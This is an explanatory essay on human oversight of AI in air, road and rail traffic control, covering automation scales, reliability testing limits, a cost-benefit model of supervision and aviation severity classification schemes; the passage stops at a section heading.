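# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical tasks: the case of traffic control

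## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI in traffic control?

Traffic control keeps aircraft, road vehicles and trains from colliding while letting them get where they are going. Air traffic controllers work in towers and radar rooms. Each one looks after a block of airspace (a *sector*) and tells the pilots inside it by radio when to turn, climb or slow down. Road traffic control relies mostly on signals, which engineers in a control centre adjust. On the railways, signallers set the routes, and interlocks (devices that block dangerous combinations of commands) keep two trains from occupying the same stretch of track at once.

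Computers have helped with all of this for decades. AI is newer, and it mostly takes the form of machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) gives four examples from air traffic control: forecasts of traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predictions of each aircraft's path, predictions of collisions, and recommended paths that avoid them. Recommending paths is part of a controller's job, so it matters who watches the system that now does it and what that person can do when it goes wrong. In human oversight, or supervision, assigned people monitor the AI and can intervene to reduce the risk of harm.

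Traffic control works on three time scales. Hours ahead, planners match the expected traffic to the space available. For example, they hold a flight at its gate because a sector on its route will be full when it gets there, or they choose signal timings for the morning rush. Minutes ahead, controllers direct individual vehicles. On the road, this happens only seconds ahead, as a signal changes for approaching cars. In the last seconds, if normal control has failed, independent automatic systems called safety nets give warnings or take action. The best known is a cockpit system that orders one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft get dangerously close.

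An overseer's job varies greatly with the time available to catch a mistake. People have hours to notice a bad flow plan issued at six in the morning, but only minutes to notice a bad turn instruction. If a safety net gives the wrong order, a person has the difficult task of recognizing the mistake and doing something else within a few seconds.

### A conflict in the air and a conflict at a junction

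One example, with made-up numbers, can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. Two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet, each at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. Their paths cross at a right angle. The eastbound aircraft is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point, and the northbound one is 84. If nobody intervenes, they will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart in a little over ten minutes.

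This is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to an accident. On these numbers the aircraft would miss each other, but the controller still has to act because 2.8 miles is less than the *separation minimum*, the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft. In airspace like this, the minimum is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and keeping either one is enough. In this example, the aircraft reach their closest point only about 22 seconds after they come within five miles of each other, and that margin has to allow for wind, slow turns and misheard instructions.

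*Severity* is how bad the outcome of a hazard would be, regardless of how likely it is. A collision between two full airliners would probably kill everyone on both planes, whether the predicted gap between them is 2.8 miles or zero. The gap affects how likely the collision is. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood, so a rare hazard can still carry a serious risk.

At a road junction, the corresponding hazard is a green light for two streams of traffic that cross. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who enters a junction 25 metres wide just before the lights change needs nearly two seconds to get clear. Signals therefore commonly hold every direction at red for a moment before releasing the next stream. This pause serves the same purpose as a separation minimum between aircraft, but is measured in time. A side-on crash kills a handful of people at worst, while a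 mid-air collision can kill hundreds.

A more important difference is whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition to which it can retreat when it fails without causing harm. A junction has a reasonable one, because turning every light red stops the cars. Aircraft have no comparable state they can reach quickly. Gaube and colleagues point out that controllers are solving a scheduling problem "in flight", where nobody can park or pause an aircraft. An overseer who switches off a faulty AI at a junction has therefore more or less dealt with the hazard, but a controller who does the same in the radar room still has two airliners converging at eight miles a minute each, so she has to be able to do the AI's job herself.

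### The task and its oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and draws on psychology, philosophy, law and computing. It is partly a response to legislation such as the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

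The word "deliberate" in the definition means that an organisation has to designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure, because a human's presence alone is not enough. The word "sufficiently" leaves open the hard question of how much risk may remain.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three things an overseer might achieve, each more demanding than the one before. In a *handover*, the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person spots a bad output from a system that is otherwise running normally and decides whether to override it. *Synergy* means the person steps in on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A controller could be excellent at handovers and poor at error detection, because taking over from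 a blank screen requires skill at controlling traffic but not at noticing the failure.

The framework separates the *task layer* from the *oversight layer*. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing, the people assigned to it, their tools and their own organisational setting. Overseers receive information from the task layer and can intervene in it.

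These are layers of roles, and one person can hold a role in both, as is normal in air traffic control. A front-line controller uses the AI's predictions to direct traffic and also watches them for mistakes. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example, each decision to accept or override a suggestion counts as an act of oversight. It's not obvious how well this fits the requirement that oversight be deliberate, but the two are compatible if the controller's employer has assigned her to check the predictions, trained her to do it and left her time for it. Otherwise, pressing the accept button mostly produces a record that a human was involved. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

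The oversight layer then splits into at least three:

- *Real-time* oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Here the overseers are the controllers and their shift supervisors. Faced with a recommendation, a controller can accept it, change it, replace it with her own plan, check with a pilot or colleague, switch off the AI function for a while, or escalate to technical support.
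- *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns across many outputs. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers go through logs (which wind estimate did the system use when it mispredicted that climb?) in weekly or monthly reviews and after incidents, and they retrain or redesign the system.
- *Compliance* oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Auditors and safety officers can demand evidence, order corrections, and suspend a system or a person.

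Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but in their own air traffic example, much of it consists of scheduled audits and reviews after incidents. The basic division between real-time and systemic oversight still seems right. Only real-time oversight can help the two airliners, while systemic oversight can help later flights by finding a fault that no single controller sees often enough to recognise.

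### From approving to auditing

The real debate about real-time oversight is how much automation to use, according to an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety. People often treat it as a binary choice about whether a human is "in the loop". The same conflict can illustrate five degrees of oversight, from strictest to loosest.

Suppose the AI's solution for the converging airliners is to turn the northbound one five degrees left now, so that it passes behind the other with about eight miles to spare. The solution is wrong because the AI lacks information that the controller has, which Gaube and colleagues list among the known failures of such systems. The pilot of a third aircraft, to the west, has just told her by radio that he is going around a thunderstorm, and the left turn would put the northbound airliner in his way.

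Under the strictest arrangement, *the person decides with AI information*. The display shows the predicted paths and marks the conflict, and the controller works out the remedy and radios it to the pilot. The missing information does no harm here because the machine doesn't propose a remedy. The controller still relies on the machine to show her the situation, and if it had failed to mark the conflict, she would have had to notice it unaided.

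Next, *the person approves each action*. The left turn appears on her screen with an accept button, and nothing reaches the pilot until she presses it. If she thinks of the radio call, she rejects the turn or picks a different one. If she is busy and the last fifty suggestions were fine, she might press the button without thinking of the call ("How well do people catch the errors of automation?" covers how often people do this).

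Under a *veto within a time window*, the system sends the turn over a data link after, say, 60 seconds unless the controller cancels it. If she spends that minute on another emergency, a faulty turn goes through that an approval requirement would have blocked. But an approval requirement would also have blocked a good turn and left the two aircraft converging, while the veto arrangement would have resolved the conflict without her. When no safe state is available, doing nothing is also dangerous. The choice between approval and veto therefore seems to depend on whether the system is wrong more often than the controller is unavailable, and on how bad each problem is.

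In a slightly looser arrangement, *the person monitors and overrides*. The system sends the turn at once and lists it on her display. She can override it, but the airliner is already turning, and she has to notice the mistake, work out a new plan and get it to the pilot with less time left. A later correction also requires a sharper turn. A five-degree turn now opens a gap of about eight miles. If the same aircraft flies straight on for eight minutes, until just under two minutes before it would breach the minimum, it needs a turn of about 23 degrees to get the same gap, ignoring wind and the time the turn takes.

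Finally, *people audit afterwards*. Nobody watches the turn as it happens, but analysts later find it in the logs, realise that the AI has no access to what pilots say on the radio, and have someone fix that. Auditing comes too late to help the three aircraft involved, but it could be very valuable, and the four stricter arrangements need it too.

"Strict" and "loose" describe who holds the authority, not which arrangement has the fewest accidents. With a reliable machine and an overloaded controller, ranking the arrangements by safety could well give a different order from ranking them by strictness.

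### Three scales for the same ground

Engineers have been building scales of this kind for almost fifty years. The most famous comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. The scale has ten levels of automation, which later writers usually paraphrase as follows. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers many options, a few options, or just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own programming calls for it. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. The SKYbrary article placed the decision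 aids then appearing at controllers' workstations between levels 2 and 5.

The ten levels are easy to remember, but they put all automation on a single scale, which hides differences in what is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed looking separately at four kinds of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be automated to a low or high degree. A radar display that automatically tracks aircraft and predicts their paths, but leaves every decision to the controller, is highly automated in the first two functions and hardly at all in the others.

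In the air traffic example of Gaube and colleagues, the AI can predict flight paths on its own, so controllers no longer need to simulate the flights in their heads. A controller who approves every action may therefore be relying on a prediction she had no part in making. She can check reasonably well for a bad choice between options, but much less well for a bad prediction, because she would use that prediction to do the checking. Parasuraman and colleagues make the more general point that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it, and can burden them with new coordination.

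Regulators need something they can apply to a product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, built on those four functions in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), and added the question of who has authority, which it understands as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. There are six levels:

- At 1A the AI helps to gather or analyse information, and at 1B it helps the person to choose. The person has full authority at both.
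- At 2A the AI can decide and act, but the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, and so keeps full authority. EASA's example is a pilot who breaks off a landing that the system had decided to continue.
- At 2B the AI takes some decisions in relative independence, while the person monitors it and can still intervene in every action. The person's authority is partial. Both share an understanding of the situation and can redistribute tasks as they go.
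- At 3A the person overrides the system only where safety or security requires it, after an alert. One operator watching a fleet of drones, who ends the flight of one of them when an alarm goes off, would be an example.
- At 3B no end user is involved.

A system gets one fixed level, the highest that its capabilities reach, however cautiously people happen to be using it on a given day.

EASA is still working on this scheme. Its March 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the guidance for comment until 12 August 2026. It would extend the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be present only remotely or not at all. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that processes information automatically with no link to decisions.

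The table lines up the five degrees with the three scales. The matches are approximate.

| Degree of supervision | Ten levels of automation | Functions the machine performs | Nearest European aviation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides with AI information | 1 | Acquires and analyses information | 1A |
| Person approves each action | 2 to 5 | Also proposes a decision; at level 5, carries it out | 1B, or 2A if the machine carries it out |
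| Person can veto within a time window | 6 | All four | 2A or 2B |
| Person monitors and overrides | 7 to 9 | All four | 2B, or 3A if the person acts only on alerts |
| People audit afterwards | 10 | All four | 3B |

A few of the cells are questionable. The ten-level scale mostly tracks decisions, so it puts a controller with excellent AI predictions but no suggested actions at level 1, the same as a controller with no help. The EASA scheme is unclear about a tool that transmits an instruction once the controller has clicked "accept". The text on 1B leaves implementation to the human, and the text on 2A covers automatic implementation of a human's decision, but a note also allows some automatic implementation at Level 1. The scheme also has no separate category for a time window, so a 60-second veto looks like 2A if the controller can actually check every instruction within the minute, and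 like 2B if she can't.

A more worrying feature of Level 3A is that the person's authority is "limited, upon alerting", so it depends on reliable alerts. In the left-turn example, the AI has no information about the third aircraft's detour and so has no basis for raising an alarm. An operator at 3A would get no warning until an independent safety net went off.

### What "strong" oversight requires

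Below, *strong* oversight means that an informed person has the time and authority to stop the action before harm occurs. The person can lack the information, the time or the authority even when the other two are present.

Under *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, an automated system should show its user its mode, its current and intended actions, and any failures of its own. This is the minimum a person needs to be informed. Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer must also be able to notice the relevant cue among everything else on the display and interpret it correctly.

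Whether a controller has enough time to intervene depends on the traffic as much as on the system's design. A one-minute veto window gives her a fair chance if it opens ten minutes before a loss of separation, but it uses up half her remaining time if it opens two minutes before.

Authority means that the person supervising the AI may override it without asking anyone, and that her override works. In Gaube and colleagues' example, controllers and their supervisors have this authority, including the power to disable a malfunctioning tool. No one can pause an aircraft in flight, so stopping an action usually means replacing it with a better one. To do that, she needs to have kept up her skill at controlling traffic by hand. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs in which automation left operators with very high levels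 of responsibility and very little to do. A person in such a job has formal authority, but it's an open question how well she could use it in practice.

So strong oversight doesn't correspond to any one row of the table. Approval of each action usually qualifies, but not when suggestions arrive faster than anyone can think about them. A veto qualifies if the person has long enough to use it, and monitoring with an override qualifies if the action takes a while to become dangerous. An audit afterwards never qualifies. EASA says in its conference paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Road junctions are the harder case, because if an AI adjusts the green lights at hundreds of them every few seconds, no informed person can stop each change in time. People can then have strong oversight only of the slower decisions, such as which timings the AI may choose from and whether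 it runs at all.

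## Why should supervision be stricter where failure can kill?

Nobody can closely supervise everything an AI does, and a controller who spends her shift approving suggestions has less attention left for the traffic. Organisations therefore have to choose which tasks to oversee closely, and they usually choose those where a failure can kill. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software in which AI agents carry out tasks, states this rule more generally: a high-stakes or irreversible action is a reason to pause for human review, while routine work should go ahead without it.

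Severity alone can't justify the rule. If an AI practically never failed, or if people practically never caught its failures, a check would be wasted effort however terrible the possible accident. The argument from severity needs some further claims:

1. A fatal error is irreversible.
2. One fault can repeat at every site that runs the same software.
3. Rare situations fall outside the data the AI learned from.
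4. Testing can't prove a very low failure rate.
5. Someone must answer for the outcome.

### Irreversible harm and shared faults

When a bad flow plan delays two hundred flights, analysts find the fault in the logs and the next plan is better. Learning from mistakes works well when they do little harm. After a fatal mistake, the correction only helps other people, so audits aren't enough in road or air traffic control. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the precautionary principle as preventing serious or irreparable harm under uncertainty. He proposes scaling human oversight to both the severity and the uncertainty of a risk.

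A tired controller who misjudges a climb endangers the aircraft in one sector, but a software fault is present wherever the software runs. In September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, an AI tool that recommends routes and schedules to the people who manage traffic flow. It began at three airports around Washington, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that less than eight weeks later it covered all 22 of the country's en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. SMART doesn't separate aircraft, so a fault in it would probably cause congestion long before it caused a collision, but the fault could affect all 22 centres at the same time.

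Supervision is more useful against a shared fault than against a one-off error, because whoever notices the fault can warn everyone else. If five controllers at different centres each have an independent 70% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.24%. That independence is doubtful, though, since all five probably have the same display and training.

Buying several programs from different suppliers and letting them vote protects against shared faults less than it seems to, as NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. The probability that at least two fail together in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't.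 Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

The claim about rare situations is plausible but easy to overstate. Accidents and near misses are uncommon, so an AI that learns from past traffic gets few examples of them. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reported in 2025 that AI couldn't adapt well enough to handle emergencies unlike anything in historical flight data. Simulation fills part of the gap. The same article describes an upgraded cockpit collision-avoidance system that engineers had run through millions of simulated near misses ("When should a machine be allowed to overrule a person?" covers such systems).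 But engineers can only simulate situations they think of. A human overseer may never have met the situation either, so her advantage has to come from something other than experience of it, such as a radio call the AI can't use or general knowledge of how pilots behave in a storm.

### Three billion hours

Butler and Finelli report that designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, over missions of one to ten hours. It's easy to calculate how much testing would show that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

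Suppose the software fails at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers must run it without failure for so long that software with a failure rate of r would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3. If r is one in a billion, T is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the general rule that showing the rate is below 10^(−x) per hour takes 3 × 10^x failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%.

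Running many copies at once shortens the time needed, but not by enough. A system that ran day and night at 22 centres would still need about 15,600 years. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, and found that even 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. Ladkin and Littlewood treat Butler and Finelli's paper and a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini as the two canonical works on the problem.

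Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and assumed that each further removal would cut the failure rate by the same factor. Meeting the ten-hour target would then require removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Even the 3 billion hours would count only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that testers must detect every failure and that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. The second condition is hard to meet in traffic control because new routes and new kinds of aircraft keep changing the traffic. A program can also have hidden dependencies. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not use satellite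 positioning, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that takes one input a day could meet their ten-hour target after about 1.3 years of testing, if testers could run and check an input every tenth of a second. A planner that issues one flow plan each morning might be slow enough, but testers couldn't judge whether a flow plan is good in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

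Newer methods try to draw stronger conclusions from the available evidence. *CUBICS* (2026) accepts that proof by mileage is impractical for rare catastrophes on the road and estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on staged deployment, in which a small fleet runs first and each period without failures justifies a cautious expansion. Another strand of that research combines failure-free operation with prior evidence that the software has no faults. These methods help most when the prior evidence is good, and good evidence is hard to get for a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands. A high benchmark score can't replace it because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, average accuracy measures capability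 and doesn't quantify reliability.

The arithmetic gives only modest support for relying on a person to make up for what testing can't show. Suppose the overseer catches 70% of failures. The AI may then fail 3.3 times as often for the same overall result, and the test shrinks from 3 billion hours to 900 million. If the overseer caught 99%, the test would still take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. So the limits of testing are a good reason not to rely on the AI alone, but they are also a reason to want independent safety nets in addition to one person.

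### When does a check pay for itself?

Whether supervision is worth having also depends on what it costs and on the mistakes that overseers themselves make. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should do the job of detecting failures. It compares expected values, using how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, what correct and incorrect decisions are worth, and how likely a failure is in the first place. A simpler model in the same spirit can tell us when to add a person to an AI. Supervision pays when

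p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·h + c

The left side is the harm the overseer prevents, where p is the share of the AI's actions that are harmful errors, d is the share of those errors she catches in time, and H is the harm one of them does if she misses it. The right side is the harm and expense she adds, where f is how often she wrongly intervenes in a good action, h is the average harm from doing so, and c is the cost of reviewing one action.

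Some illustrative values are p = 0.00001, d = 0.7, H = 100 million, f = 0.001, h = 100,000 and c = 5, with H, h and c in the same currency. Supervision saves 0.00001 × 0.7 × 100 million = 700 per action. Wrong interventions cost about 100 and the review costs 5, so the total cost is about 105, well below the saving. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Case | Saved per action | Cost per action | Net |
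|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 700 | 105 | +595 |
| H = 10,000 | 0.07 | 105 | −105 |
| h = 1 million | 700 | 1,005 | −305 |
| p = one in a billion | 0.07 | 105 | −105 |

The low-stakes case slightly understates the value of supervision, because a wrong intervention is unlikely to cost 100,000 when a real error costs only 10,000. But even if wrong interventions cost nothing, the review would cost 5 to save 0.07.

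The last row is a problem for the argument from severity. H is still 100 million, but supervision isn't worth its cost because the AI is so reliable. On these numbers, supervision is worth its cost only if the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate of about 1.5 in a million.

However, somebody has to know that the AI does better before they relax supervision. By the same calculation as before, but with actions in place of hours, it takes about 2 million actions without a harmful error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5 in a million. In the low-stakes case, the break-even rate is about 1.5%, so about 200 actions are enough. The amount of evidence needed to justify relaxing supervision therefore grows roughly in proportion to the harm. I think this is the best version of the argument from severity, and it doesn't assume that the AI is bad.

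Testing a busy system over two million actions is feasible, but an H of 100 million is low for a collision between airliners. If 300 people died, that would be about 333,000 per life, even with the aircraft counted as worth nothing. If H is 10 billion, the test requires about 200 million actions, all performed under conditions like those of future use.

Safety engineers also often apply a stricter standard than breaking even. Teichmann describes the rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an organisation keeps reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule could justify a check that cost somewhat more than it saved. In the low-stakes case, though, the check costs 1,500 times what it saves, which is grossly disproportionate. The rule doesn't justify the check when h is 1 million either, because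 most of the loss there is extra harm, not expense.

The model's most doubtful simplification is that d is a fixed number. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails without an alert. Their reaction times and corrections varied with the severity of the failure and how mentally occupied they were. Adding supervision can also make it worse, as *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews deteriorate when requests come too often or under time pressure. If reviewing everything pushed d down to 0.1, supervision would save 100 per action and cost 105 ("How well do people catch the errors of automation?" covers measured rates). This supports reserving close review for the actions that matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends layering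 forms of oversight by stakes, with a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value.

### What if the machine errs less than the person checking it?

People make fatal mistakes in traffic control too. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reported that the tower controllers had warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft. While the investigation was still under way, experts agreed that human error had played some part, in the cockpits or in the tower. This raises the question of why people should be allowed to overrule an AI that makes fewer errors than they do.

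One reply is that an overseer can be useful even if she makes more mistakes than the AI. In the worked example, she wrongly intervenes in one good action in 1,000, while the AI errs once in 100,000. She is wrong a hundred times as often, but a missed error does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong intervention, so supervision is still worthwhile.

This reply shows that a lower error rate doesn't by itself make supervision pointless, but not that supervision makes traffic safer, which depends heavily on h. Suppose the only serious harm from a wrong intervention is that it sometimes causes the same disaster that supervision is meant to prevent. Then h = 100,000 means that this happens after one wrong intervention in 1,000, and h = 1 million means one in 100. The break-even rate is about one in 144. I know of no general reason why the real rate should be below that, and it surely differs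 between a quiet sector and a crowded approach.

An organisation can also make wrong interventions less dangerous, for example by having separate software check the controller's new instruction for conflicts before it goes out.

### Delay has victims too

Supervision takes time, and the delay can kill people, for example when an approval request sits unanswered while two aircraft converge. The model has no separate term for this risk, but one is easy to add. With the original values, supervision is no longer worthwhile if waiting for the overseer causes the same disaster more than about six times in a million actions.

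Delay can also mean putting off a useful system for years. WVIA reported that the FAA was still thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, so many worked mandatory overtime. If an AI tool could spare tired controllers some of their conflicts, every extra month of testing would prolong a safety risk, even though nobody could identify the victims. But Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes Reagan airport, objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

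A system can be supervised while in service. An advisory tool can start helping controllers while they check its suggestions, and a staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach. This answers the objection about long delays in adoption, at least where the tool is useful in an advisory role. It doesn't answer the objection about seconds, which is a reason to choose a veto or override power rather than an approval requirement.

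### Answering for the outcome afterwards

Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision and said of the human traffic managers, "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge." But he also said that the software draws on more than 200 data sources to find the best path for every flight in the country. No manager can redo that calculation, so she would be accountable for a recommendation she can only check in outline.

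Critics of real-time supervision can reasonably say that accountability doesn't need it. A manufacturer can answer for a defective part without having approved each flight that used it. Similarly, the law could hold a supplier or an air traffic organisation responsible for an AI's errors, with auditors to enforce the rules and compensation for victims. This might even be fairer than blaming whoever was on shift. It does require good records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that reviewing AI agents after the fact requires a record of what they did, not just what they predicted.

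This objection defeats only one of the five claims, that someone must answer for the outcome, and that claim gives little support to real-time control on its own. Liability gives a company a reason to build a safer system, but the company still won't know how often that system will fail, and liability can't redirect an aircraft. If a control room keeps a person in charge for accountability, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that person on cases where the system is wrong and not counting overrides against them in productivity targets.

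## How is the severity of a failure assessed?

The argument for close supervision depends on how much harm a failure could do, so someone has to estimate that harm before a system goes into service. Safety engineers for aircraft, trains, cars and chemical plants all do this in roughly the same way:

1. Identify the hazard.
2. Trace the outcomes it could credibly lead to.
3. Give each outcome a severity class.
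4. Estimate how likely each outcome is.
5. Set a safety target, usually a maximum failure rate.
6. Decide what protection would meet the target.

*Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), a manual for air navigation services, follows the same order, from hazards to effects, then severity, then safety objectives. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) has a similar procedure for changes to the US air traffic system, and its instructions show how much judgment each step takes.

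Engineers looking for hazards consider both equipment that stops working and equipment that keeps working but gives wrong information, which is often worse. If an aircraft is landing in cloud and the radio beam guiding it to the runway disappears, the pilot breaks off the landing, and the FAA rates the effect as minimal. If the beam is wrong, the aircraft may fly into the ground, which is catastrophic. An AI that proposes headings can also fail in either way, and a blank screen is much easier to notice than a wrong heading.

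An outcome counts as credible if it can reasonably be expected under the stated conditions within 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. *Guidance Material*, a European text on tracing the effects of hazards, groups the factors that make an outcome better or worse under three headings: the effect on the air traffic service, exposure, and recovery. Existing defences count too, but under the FAA's rules only if they are already in operation and have been shown to work. For example, a team can count a controller as a defence against bad headings only once she has shown that she catches them, not while her training is still planned.

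The team must settle severity before likelihood, presumably so that nobody picks a milder outcome because the worse one seems rare. It then places each outcome in one of five likelihood bands. "Frequent" means at least once in 1,000 operations or hours, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion. The three bands in between each span a factor of 100. A record with no failures doesn't prove that the likelihood is zero, because the facility may not have encountered the dangerous situation yet. Where data are lacking, the FAA prefers modelling, with expert judgment as the fallback.

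Severity and likelihood together determine whether a risk is high, medium or low. A change with a high risk can't go ahead until someone reduces that risk. A catastrophic outcome is a high risk, however improbable, if a single fault could cause it or if one fault could disable several parts of the system together. The FAA's example of the second case is a pair of redundant computers running the same software.

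The one-in-a-billion figure comes from aircraft certification. Engineers started from a target of one catastrophic accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about a hundred different failures could cause such an accident, and gave each an equal share of the target.

### Severity classes for air traffic

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, publishes a sample set of severity classes in its *Safety Management Manual*. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) reproduces them. The table lists them beside the FAA's classes and includes the FAA's example distances for two aircraft in the air.

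| Class | ICAO | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths; aircraft or equipment destroyed | Accident with at least one death |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; staff too overloaded to do their job reliably; serious injury | Almost no time to react, or a non-fatal accident; under 100 feet apart |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; staff less able to cope; injury | Timely action needed, but a collision never imminent; 100 to 500 feet apart |
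| Minor | Nuisance, operating limits or emergency procedures | Action needed, with ample time; over 500 feet apart |
| Negligible (ICAO) or minimal (FAA) | Few consequences | Little or no effect on the service |

The FAA's and ICAO's severity classes don't quite match. The FAA classes an accident that kills one person as catastrophic, but the same accident falls between two of ICAO's descriptions. ICAO's definitions also include the state of the staff, so a failure that leaves controllers too overloaded to be relied on is hazardous even if no aircraft has come close to another.

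ICAO rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from A (catastrophic) to E. In its sample matrix, 3A (a catastrophic outcome that is unlikely but possible) is intolerable, while 2A and 1A are tolerable with mitigation. ICAO expects each organisation to adapt the matrix to its own operations.

A failure's severity rating depends on whether the team rates what happened or what could have happened. If the two converging airliners from the first section pass 2.8 nautical miles (about 17,000 feet) apart, the event is minor by the FAA's distances, even though the same conflict could have led to a mid-air collision.

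### Scoring an incident afterwards

European investigators have a tool that is meant to account for both the actual distance and the danger. The *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes this Risk Analysis Tool, which is a set of scoring sheets. The tool's severity score has two parts, *risk of collision* and *controllability*.

Risk of collision combines the remaining separation with the aircraft's closing speed. Investigators express the horizontal and vertical separation as percentages of the required minimums and use the higher percentage. They also measure the horizontal and vertical closing speeds at the moment the aircraft lost separation, and use the worse of the two. In the example above, the airliners keep 56% of the 5-mile minimum and are closing at about 560 knots, far above the 150 knots EUROCONTROL gives as an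 example of a medium rate.

To assess controllability, investigators ask whether the controller detected the conflict, made a sound plan and carried it out. They then score the warnings, the recovery and the pilots' reactions. This is meant to separate control from luck. An incident scores as less severe if the controller was already turning one of the airliners than if nobody had noticed the conflict, even if the aircraft passed at the same distance. If a cockpit collision-avoidance system prevents a collision because the controller didn't act in time, investigators record that the defences on the ground failed.

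For technical failures, EUROCONTROL's tool considers only the worst credible effect on operations, so a radar failure gets the same severity at three in the morning as at rush hour. If the available data support 70% or less of the severity score, EUROCONTROL recommends classing the severity as "not determined".

The EU has since added a common scheme for all aviation incidents. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) bases severity on the most likely type of accident the event could have become and how many people might have died. According to *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS*, the regulation's annex gives a procedure for converting Risk Analysis Tool scores into the common scheme.

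### Integrity levels and "as low as reasonably practicable"

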